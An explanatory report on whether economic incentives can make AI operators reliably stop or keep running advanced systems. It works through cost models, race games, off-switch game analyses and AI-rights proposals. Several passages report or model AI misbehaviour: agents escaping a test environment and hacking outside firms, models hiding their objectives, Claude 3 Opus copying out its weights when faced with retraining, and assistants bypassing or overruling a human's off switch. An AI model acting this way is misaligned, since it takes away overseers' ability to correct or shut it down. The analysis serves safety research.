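# Whether economic incentives can make humans reliably willing to keep advanced AI systems running or shut them down

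## Who decides to stop an AI system, and what it costs them

Advanced AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run in data centres, on chips that the companies own or rent and that people can switch off. Whether people would switch off a dangerous system in time depends partly on what they would lose by doing so. Shutting a system down interrupts sales, leaves expensive equipment idle and gives rivals a chance to pull ahead, and those who would have to order the shutdown are often those who would bear these losses. Some writers on AI safety have therefore turned to economic incentives, which change what people gain or lose when they stop an AI system or let it run.

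An AI system's operator is the company or person who can decide whether it keeps running. A stop decision is the operator's choice between halting the system and letting it run, made before anyone knows for certain whether it is dangerous. Much of the difficulty comes from this uncertainty. Once the danger is certain, probably few people would need an incentive to act, though by then it may be too late.

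### Four ways of stopping

"Stopping" an AI system can mean four things. The first is a pause, which halts training (the long computation that turns data into a working model), testing or use with the intention to resume. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

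A company can also withhold a model from customers, temporarily or permanently, while staff test it or use it internally. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, which was still unreleased, could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades.

Shutdown means switching off a running system because it is or may be dangerous. Retirement means taking a model out of service as planned, for commercial or technical reasons, usually because a newer one has replaced it.

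A US government order led to a prominent shutdown in 2026. The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in order to comply, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains. The government had lifted the order by 1 July, as Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay written while the models were disabled, remarked that outsiders could hardly tell this shutdown from a pause that a company had chosen under its own rules. The essay explained that such a pause delays the building of the next model and takes effect before release, whereas the June order withdrew models already in use.

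Shutdown comes in degrees. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for handling AI emergencies, lists four: taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying the model and its data, and forbidding redeployment until independent reviewers approve. It also lists milder measures, such as blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs and banning high-stakes uses. An operator who is reluctant to shut a system down fully may well accept one of these. All of these measures depend on the developer still controlling access to the model, because nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are public.

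Retiring an old model, shutting down the newest one and pausing training cost a company very different amounts. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that, according to Anthropic's IPO prospectus, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in one quarter. If that quarter was typical, retiring an old model would lose little revenue, while shutting down the newest one would affect most sales. Pausing training loses no sales at first, but it does months later, when the next model would have been on the market.

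### Who can give the order

The person closest to the system is an engineer or security analyst on duty. O'Brien and his co-authors would give the work to a security operations centre, a team that watches for trouble around the clock. In one of their hypothetical cases, the team finds a model giving out dangerous biological information and alerts the company's chief information security officer, and the company withdraws the model after an emergency meeting. They would let some restrictions trigger automatically, for failures that spread too fast to wait for a meeting. An engineer who raises a false alarm risks losing the respect of colleagues and perhaps a job. Many AI company staff also hold shares, including some promised to them but not yet theirs, so they too lose money if a stop lowers the share price.

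Executives, who rank above the engineers, are responsible for revenue and for keeping the company competitive. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes the structure set out in Anthropic's filings. Management runs the company from day to day, and chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Its power to check the founders may be limited, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

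Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives the board a legal ground for stopping an AI system even when that is costly, but it is much less clear that the duty would ever compel the board to do so.

Outside investors cannot give orders. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have no voice at all in how the company is run. But they can sell their shares and put pressure on executives. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a hypothetical in which a rival releases a stronger model, analysts conclude that Anthropic is too slow and too safe, and its executives face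 hostile earnings calls, even if holding back was right.

Cloud providers own many of the machines and could in principle cut the power themselves. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, its suppliers and resellers of its models, according to Yeni Şafak, and Anthropic owes rent for chips and servers however its business is doing. If Anthropic paused its systems, a supplier would therefore keep collecting rent as long as Anthropic stayed solvent, but the supplier would presumably lose that rent if it cut the power itself.

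Each customer can stop using a system without halting it for anyone else, but customers also risk a sudden loss of service. After the June order, a law firm's note published by Mondaq, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code systems for hidden connections to the two models, and to disable or reroute them. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the biggest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months. A few customers have leverage over Anthropic because they supply so much of its revenue. Two clients account for about a fifth of it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

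Governments can force an unwilling operator to stop a system, and the Mondaq note calls the June order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. But governments also have reasons to hesitate. According to the Axios account of the slowdown debate, roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and officials fear handing the lead to China. Governments may also stop a system for reasons unrelated to its dangers. When the order came, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and a critic quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* wanted such decisions insulated from "impulse and political favoritism".

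### The sums at stake

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company had to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Observer reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to 30 September 2026. It also reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion of that due within a year. The shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, valuing the company at about $1.6 trillion, according to the German stock report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

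OpenAI has not listed its shares, and its revenue figures come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites one such person for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. It puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at about $17 billion, but cautions that the two companies have counted revenue differently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story, cites people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook. It also reports a valuation of $1.25 trillion in the latest financing and around $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade.

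Some rough arithmetic turns these totals into a cost of stopping, meaning what the operator itself loses by it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $185 million a day. That is a ceiling on the daily sales lost if every model went dark, since some customers have paid in advance and would wait. Idle equipment comes on top. Under a single set of contracts, with SpaceXAI, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports, or roughly $100 million a day whether the chips are busy or not. (A pause in training alone would idle only part of them.)

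The loss in share value could be much larger than both. A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would erase some $160 billion, nearly five times its revenue for those nine months. No one knows that a stop would cause such a fall, and investors might even reward a company for containing a danger. But the price is sensitive even to news about a competitor. Anthropic's shares slipped 3.2 per cent in overnight trading when news of OpenAI's weak sales broke, although *Anthropic Aktie* suggests that some holders may have been taking profits after a sharp rise.

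In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to withdraw AI models once customers had built products on them. A shutdown would break those customers' applications, send them to competitors and leave careful companies behind careless ones. Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta had pulled Galactica, a model that invented facts, within three days, but neither system had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that operators might need extra support to manage shutdown properly, and suggested regulatory oversight, industry standards and "financial incentives" as possible forms of support. The last could include payments for stopping a system as well as penalties for keeping it running.

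### Late stops and needless stops

An operator can make the error of a late stop, which is running a system after its expected harm (the size of the harm weighted by its probability) exceeds its benefit, or of a needless stop, which is halting a system while its benefit is still greater. Whether a decision is an error depends on the evidence at the time, so an operator who runs a system at a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe for a modest gain has made the first error even if no catastrophe occurs.

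A needless stop is harder to identify than a late one. If an operator stops a system too late and disaster follows, everyone sees it, but no disaster follows either a needless stop or a well-judged one. The June order shows how hard such cases are to settle. Anthropic said the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would all but end the release of new frontier models. If Anthropic's account is right, the stop was needless, but the account comes from the company that lost the sales, and Zafar's headline says that the Commerce Department never explained its order.

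A needless stop immediately costs the operator and its customers, whereas much of the cost of a late stop may fall on people with no connection to either. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes, so that liability beyond its assets and insurance has no effect on its choices. Operators would still bear some of the consequences. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that a serious incident at any AI company could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them.

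Humans are "reliably" willing to run or stop a system if they rarely stop it too late or needlessly, even when money is at stake, rivals are advancing and the evidence is unclear. Both errors matter because an operator could avoid every late stop by never running anything. Halting a worthless test system after a clear alarm is weak evidence of this reliability. Unclear evidence may also become the normal case. Nolan reports that Anthropic has admitted that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their makers intended) may decline. Incentives can raise or lower an operator's stopping threshold, the probability of serious harm above which it stops, but unless the evidence improves, fewer late stops mean more needless ones.

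### Assuring the machine and assuring the public

Whether a human will order an AI system to stop is a separate question from whether the system will comply. Anthropic's prospectus lists "self-preserving behaviors" among the ways autonomous systems could do harm, and AI safety researchers call a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off corrigibility. The question here is about the human's willingness. The system's willingness is relevant only because some proposals try to influence the system through the human.

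Those proposals assume an AI system that acts to keep itself running, and they aim to assure it that people will keep it on. If the system could count on this because people profit from it, it would have less to gain from hiding, copying itself elsewhere or resisting its operators. But the more an operator earns from a running system, the harder it is to assure the public that the operator will switch it off when it should.

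Companies currently earn money by keeping a model running as long as it sells, though nobody designed the market to reward this. Once a newer generation replaces the model, the commercial reason to keep it fades within months. In principle, an incentive could support both keeping systems running and shutting them down if it paid people to run safe systems and charged them for running dangerous ones. But someone would have to tell the two apart when deciding whether to stop a system, and at that point nobody knows for certain.

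## When a self-interested operator will stop: a worked model

A simple model can show how far financial incentives shift the threshold at which an operator stops a system. It assumes that the operator cares only about its own gains and losses and judges each risk by its expected loss. If the operator keeps the system running, harm of size H occurs with probability p. If it stops the system, it loses b but removes that risk.

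### Two thresholds

Suppose for now that society also loses b when the system stops. Letting it run costs society pH on average, so society should want a stop once pH exceeds b. Dividing by H gives society's threshold:

p > b / H

The operator faces a different sum, because it may not pay for the harm. Let q be the chance that it has to pay, and let A be its assets plus its insurance, which is the most it can pay. Its expected bill for running on is p times q times the smaller of H and A. If someone offers it a payment s for stopping, a stop costs it only b − s. It therefore stops when

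p > (b − s) / (q × min(H, A))

where min(H, A) means the smaller of the two.

This example uses invented figures of b = 5, H = 1,000 and A = 100, in billions of dollars, with q = 0.5 and no payment for stopping. Society's threshold for stopping is a probability of disaster of 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent, while the operator's is 5/(0.5 × 100), or 10 per cent. If the probability is 5 per cent, the operator saves 5 by running on and expects to pay 2.5 in damages. It therefore runs on past the point where society would want it to stop, although it has read the evidence correctly and the expected harm is 50.

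Much of the gap arises because the operator is judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) notes that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In his larger example, an electricity company has only a hundred million to lose, so it builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The core of the formula above appears in a footnote to his article. A risk-neutral firm takes up an activity when the benefit exceeds the cost of its precautions plus the probability of an accident times its assets, but the last term should be the probability times the whole loss. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion for individuals, who engage too often in a harmful activity if their assets are smaller than the harm.

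An operator, however rich, can also avoid paying damages if nobody sues it successfully. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize economists for conflating this "disappearing defendant" problem with the judgment-proof one. In the formula, q is the chance of being caught and A is the ability to pay. When the harm exceeds the operator's assets, halving either q or A doubles the threshold. Once the assets exceed the harm, extra wealth has no effect, but a low q still raises the threshold. For AI, q may well be low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

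Shavell found the judgment-proof problem milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. The negligence rule does not improve the decision to stop. An operator that stops owes nothing under either rule, and one that keeps running past society's threshold faces the same capped damages, so the operator's own threshold stays at 10 per cent.

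Such an operator won't fix the problem by buying insurance either. If it has assets of 100 and faces a possible harm of 1,000, nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward damages it could not have paid itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines frontier AI, concludes that only a mandate would make judgment-proof firms insure.

The model makes the simplifying assumption that society loses the same b as the operator. If most of the operator's customers move to an equally safe rival, society loses much less. With a social loss of 1, society's threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. If the system does a great deal of good that its owner can't charge for, and society would lose 20, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. Both thresholds are still well below the operator's 10 per cent. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a general version of this result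 for AI agents that hackers might compromise: when part of the loss falls on outsiders, a firm deploys at least as much AI as society would want.

This model also assumes that stopping removes the danger. If a risk of 0.3 per cent remains afterwards, both thresholds rise by 0.3 points, because only the avoidable part of the risk counts. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the effect of a pause during which nobody learns anything depends on computing power. If computing power stays constant, the pause just adds time spent with the existing system. If it keeps growing, the company crosses the later, more dangerous stages faster when it resumes. In one scenario, a twelve-month pause at the very start cuts the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but the paper warns that faster catching-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

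### Paying an operator to stop

A payment for stopping can lower the operator's threshold from 10 per cent to society's 0.5 per cent. The operator expects to bear 50 of the 1,000 in harm, or a twentieth, so the thresholds match if it also bears a twentieth of b, the cost of stopping. The payment must then cover the other 95 per cent of b, which is 4.75.

The payer has to know b, but an operator knows its own lost sales and idle equipment much better than a government does, and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. The table shows that even small errors in estimating b matter a great deal.

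| Case (billions of dollars, invented) | Society's threshold | Operator's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No payment, b = 5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Payment of 4.75, b = 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Payment of 4.75, but b is really 5.5 | 0.55% | 1.5% |
| Payment of 4.75, but b is really 4.5 | 0.45% | Stops even at zero danger |
| No payment, extra stake of 5 in running on | 0.5% | 20% |

An error of half a billion in estimating b moves the operator's threshold by one percentage point, which is twice society's entire threshold. The operator divides what it has left to lose by 50, while society divides by 1,000, so an error in the payment moves the operator's threshold twenty times as far as the same amount would move society's. If the payment is too large, the operator stops needlessly and keeps the excess. If it is too small, the operator again stops too late. A flat payment cannot avoid this trade-off, because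 the operator receives the same amount whether the system it halts is harmless or lethal.

Under full liability, by contrast, an operator that expected to pay for the whole harm would have a threshold of b/H whatever its costs were, and nobody else would need to know b. But a judgment-proof firm could not pay that much.

The last row of the table is relevant to proposals to give humans a financial interest in keeping AI systems on. The stake of 5 could be a bonus or a share of revenue that the operator forfeits when it stops. This stake doubles the operator's threshold, and each extra billion raises it by two percentage points. Society's threshold does not change, because the stake only transfers money.

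Which error deserves more attention depends partly on which is more common, and the records are lopsided. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines 1,213 incidents in which AI was involved in harm, and in about 80 per cent of them nobody stopped anything. But a collection of harmful incidents can hardly contain needless stops, and in some of the cases nobody had the technical means to stop the system in time, so the figure doesn't establish that late stops are four times as common as needless ones.

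Paying only when the danger exceeds a threshold looks better. Suppose a fund pays 6 for a stop, but only if an assessor finds that the probability of disaster was above 0.5 per cent. The operator stops above that level, because the payment more than covers its loss, and keeps running below it, where there is no payment. The scheme works for any cost of stopping up to about 6.25, so the fund no longer needs to know b precisely.

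The scheme needs a good assessor instead. Suppose the assessor recognises 80 per cent of the dangerous cases and wrongly certifies 10 per cent of the safe ones as dangerous, and the operator must stop before it hears the verdict. The operator then expects 4.8 for stopping a dangerous system and 0.6 for stopping a safe one, which is still just enough to make it choose correctly when b is 5. If the assessor does no better than a coin toss, the operator expects 3 in either case, so the scheme becomes a flat payment of 3, with a threshold of 4 per cent.

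An assessor with a stake in the answer would be worse than one who is only inaccurate. If the operator were the assessor, it could declare danger whenever it wanted to retire an old model, and collect 6 for a shutdown it had already planned. If the fund were the assessor, it would save 6 each time it found no danger, and operators who expected that finding would keep their systems running. Experiments described later in this report suggest that money might also change what people honestly believe about p. So the assessor needs to gain nothing from either answer and have enough access to the system to tell whether it is dangerous.

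### The objection that operators would suffer too

The formula so far counts only damages, but a catastrophe would also hurt the people who run AI companies. If the operator also loses 100 of its own in a disaster, say in future profits that no court could have seized, its expected loss triples from 50p to 150p and its threshold falls from 10 to 3.3 per cent. For the threshold to fall to 0.5 per cent, the operator would have to lose 950 of its own, nearly as much as the whole harm.

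Large AI companies have a lot to lose in a disaster. If one wiped out Anthropic's market value of about $1.6 trillion and a stop cost only $5 billion in sales, a shareholder who cared about nothing else would want a stop once the probability of disaster reached about 0.3 per cent. But if the stop itself took 10 per cent off the company's value, the shareholder would not want one until the probability reached 10 per cent. That threshold would be the same whether the disaster killed nobody or millions, because a purely self-interested operator counts only its own losses.

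Rivals weaken the objection further. Stopping does not protect an operator from a catastrophe that somebody else causes, so the operator considers only how much its own stop lowers the risk. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme case. Two players race to deploy AI that can do any human cognitive task, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. If the first deployment fails, both are ruined. A player deciding whether to lead or follow faces the same ruin either way, so it does not affect the choice. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which both rush to deploy even though the expected result is negative, and the region grows as the catastrophe gets larger.

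Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get nearly the opposite result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI from moment to moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In equilibria where the firms' choices depend only on the current state of the race, both firms race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain either racing or restraint. When the danger is high, they can sustain restraint but not flat-out racing.

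The two models differ mainly in how a rival responds when an operator holds back. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the rival keeps going, so waiting gains the operator nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other, and a firm that pauses can expect its rival to have its own reasons for avoiding disaster. Tan mentions a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference from his own result to their players choosing before the race begins.

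Tan's assumptions seem too bleak for ordinary commercial competition, where coming second can still be worth billions. But Fudenberg and Koh's result is only partly reassuring, because their firms count only their own lost profits, so a danger that is "low" by their standard could still be intolerable to everybody else. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, which real AI companies do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a disaster likewise reduces every competitor's payoff to zero, and the competitors still cut safety to improve their chances of winning.

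Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify this with a model of three AI companies, each of which counts only its own share, a third, of the hazard that its speed adds. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. The prize for coming first explains most of the difference, and counting too little of the hazard explains only a small part.

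These are illustrations, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and then set the strength of the contest so that companies would race that fast. He can show only how strong the contest has to be if they do. He also finds that when one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its sacrifice achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

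Shareholders are unlikely to provide the missing restraint. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), investors demand compensation for their exposure to a possible economy-wide loss from AI, but each treats the probability of that loss as given because no single investment changes it much.

### Several operators at once

The risk grows with the number of operators, even if each is fairly careful. Suppose five operators each have a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly keeping it running. (This figure is unrelated to the 10 per cent threshold above.) The chance that all five stop in time is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one does not is about 41 per cent. To reduce that to 10 per cent, each operator's chance of error would have to fall to about 2 per cent.

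Needless stops don't build up in this way. If one operator in five halts a safe system, its customers can often switch to another, but a single operator stopping too late may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The operators may not be independent. If all five rely on the same faulty safety test, they tend to fail together, and the chance that at least one fails is between 10 and 41 per cent. Imitation is more worrying because it can raise each operator's chance of error. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simulated race adjusted their choices to their opponent's earlier ones, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to take the unsafe option. One reckless operator could therefore change the behaviour of the other four. Rivalry also raises b directly. If stopping gives competitors a lead worth another 5, the operator's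 cost and threshold both double, the latter to 20 per cent.

### The off-switch game

So far only the human has had a choice, but an advanced AI system might have one too if it could disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a system would prefer to leave the switch enabled.

Their system's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative and only the human knows U. The system can act without asking, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the system off, which yields zero.

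If the human allows exactly those actions that do good, waiting keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses. The system never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks that U could have either sign. This holds even when it is highly confident in its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the value of deferring to the human as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E[ ] is the average over the system's beliefs. The first term is the expected value of waiting for the human's decision. The second is the expected value of acting at once or of switching itself off, whichever is higher. If Δ is negative, the system has an incentive not to ask.

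That can happen when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool: it had better not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a system whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′(U) measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the system's best guess. Deference pays if the system is uncertain and the human responds to what is actually at stake. A system that is certain of U should defer only to a perfectly rational human.

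### Deferring to a human with money at stake

The general formula for Δ holds for any human behaviour, so it applies to someone with money at stake. A human who earns k if the system proceeds will allow any action with U above −k. One who earns s for stopping it will allow only actions with U above s.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system assigns probability 0.5 to U = +10, 0.2 to U = +2, 0.2 to U = −4 and 0.1 to U = −20. Acting without asking is then worth 2.6 on average.

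| The human's interest | Actions the human allows | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10, +2 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 for letting it run | +10, +2, −4 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 25 for letting it run | All | 2.6 | 0 |
| 5 for stopping it | +10 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 12 for stopping it | None | 0 | −2.6 |

Paying a human either to keep the system running or to stop it reduces the value of asking that human for permission. When the system expects its action to do good on average, a human with a very large stake in running allows everything, so deferring is no better or worse for the system than acting alone. A human with a large payment for stopping blocks good actions as well as bad ones, which gives a well-meaning system a reason to disable the switch. When the system expects its action to do harm on average, the better alternative to asking is to switch itself off, and asking a human who allows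 everything is worse than that.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions, so it can represent a human whose judgement money has biased in one direction. In the example, good actions contribute 5.4 to the average and bad ones subtract 2.8. If the human stops every bad action, the system does better by asking than by acting without asking until the human also blocks 52 per cent of the good ones. If the human stops only half of the bad actions, that limit falls to 26 per cent.

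A system that accounts for the money can also interpret the human's orders differently. If someone who earns 5 from a running system orders it to stop, only the −20 outcome can explain the order. If the same person lets it continue, that rules out only the −20 outcome. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Milli and co-authors, who found that when the human is not perfectly rational, a system that infers what the human really wants can do better than one that simply obeys. This is awkward for safety engineers because the same reasoning would allow a system to overrule a human it wrongly believes has been bribed.

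It also matters whose interests U represents. If U represents the operator's interests, including the operator's earnings, then the operator's choice is rational by definition and the system defers to it, but the public gains little from that deference. With the figures used earlier, continuing to run the system is worth 5 − 1,000p to society. The operator allows it to run until p reaches 10 per cent, when that value is −95, and a perfectly deferential system would obey the operator throughout.

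### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human has all the relevant knowledge, an assumption that is least plausible for the most capable systems. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation.

In the main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code was written for 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern). All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of zero, and running it has the following payoffs.

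| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Running legacy code yields −1 at worst, so the average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs it without asking and asks only about modern code. So even a perfectly rational human and an assistant with exactly the same goals can do best when the assistant sometimes bypasses the switch.

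Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the full number, the assistant's best plan is to run one kind without asking and ask only about the other. The human can then infer from being asked which kind of code is waiting, and can use that hint better with the full version number.

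A large enough payment to the human spoils this arrangement. Suppose the human in the file example receives more than 5 whenever the code runs. The human then agrees to modern code even on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and the average falls from 1.75 to 0.5. A payment of more than 5 for refusing has the same effect, because the human then turns down modern code on version 2.0 as well. Smaller payments change nothing, since 5 is at stake each time the assistant asks. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking carries no penalty, which earlier work had found necessary for the main results of the original game. An operator that has to halt a system while investigating would not meet this condition.

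These results all concern a system whose goal is the human's good. They do not apply to a system whose main goal is to keep running. The more the human earns by never pressing the switch, the less reason such a system has to disable it.

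## Proposals to make humans profit from keeping AI systems running

An AI system that expects people to keep it running because they profit from it has less reason to resist them or conceal aims they would dislike. This argument requires the system to understand what people stand to gain and plan accordingly, but unlike the off-switch game, it does not require the system to have goodwill.

Some current models react to threats to their aims. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, cites an experiment by Greenblatt and co-authors on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy out its own weights between 35 and 80 per cent of the time when it had information about new training that conflicted with its values, against 0.5 per cent without that information. Because the threat was retraining, a promise to keep a system running would do little to prevent such behaviour unless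 it also covered changes to the system's aims.

### Shutdown as an attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) offers the most developed proposal. It treats humans and a capable AI with different goals as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack is anything that keeps the AI from its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing theirs. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

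| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attack brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. So both attack and end up with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

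Salib and Goldstein argue that an owner will switch off or reprogram even a profitable AI system if it shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, because the replacement is worth much more. The company keeps the benefit of the replacement, while everybody bears the risk that the AI retaliates. The operator in the worked model instead stops too late, but the two cases are compatible because replacing an old model costs far less than halting the best-selling one. A system with a better successor waiting is therefore at much greater risk from its owner than the current flagship is.

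Salib and Goldstein assume these payoffs, and they acknowledge that one could also describe the situation as an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as the other does too. Conflict would then not be the default, and the case for a drastic legal remedy would be weaker.

### A right to survive and a right to trade

A legal right not to be switched off would keep humans from destroying the AI, but they would still make it work almost entirely for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI would then get 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

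This peace is fragile. Suppose a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, leaving them with at most 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, in which case the AI would do better to attack.

The AI also has little reason to believe the promise. Humans must give up whatever the right gives the AI, so they gain by withdrawing the right later. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a further reason to act against it while they can still win. A company could even technically keep the promise by preserving the model while giving nearly all the company's computers to a successor.

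Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as corporations can. An AI might trade a vaccine design for computing time to use for its own goals. Without an enforceable contract, each party would be tempted to take what the other provided and give nothing in return. Courts can remove that temptation by enforcing the trade, but they could not enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs promised never to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left and nobody to sue.

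In the example, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 a successful attack would have brought, so both do better by continuing to trade. Because the arrangement makes humans richer, they have a reason to honour it that a bare right to survive would not give them.

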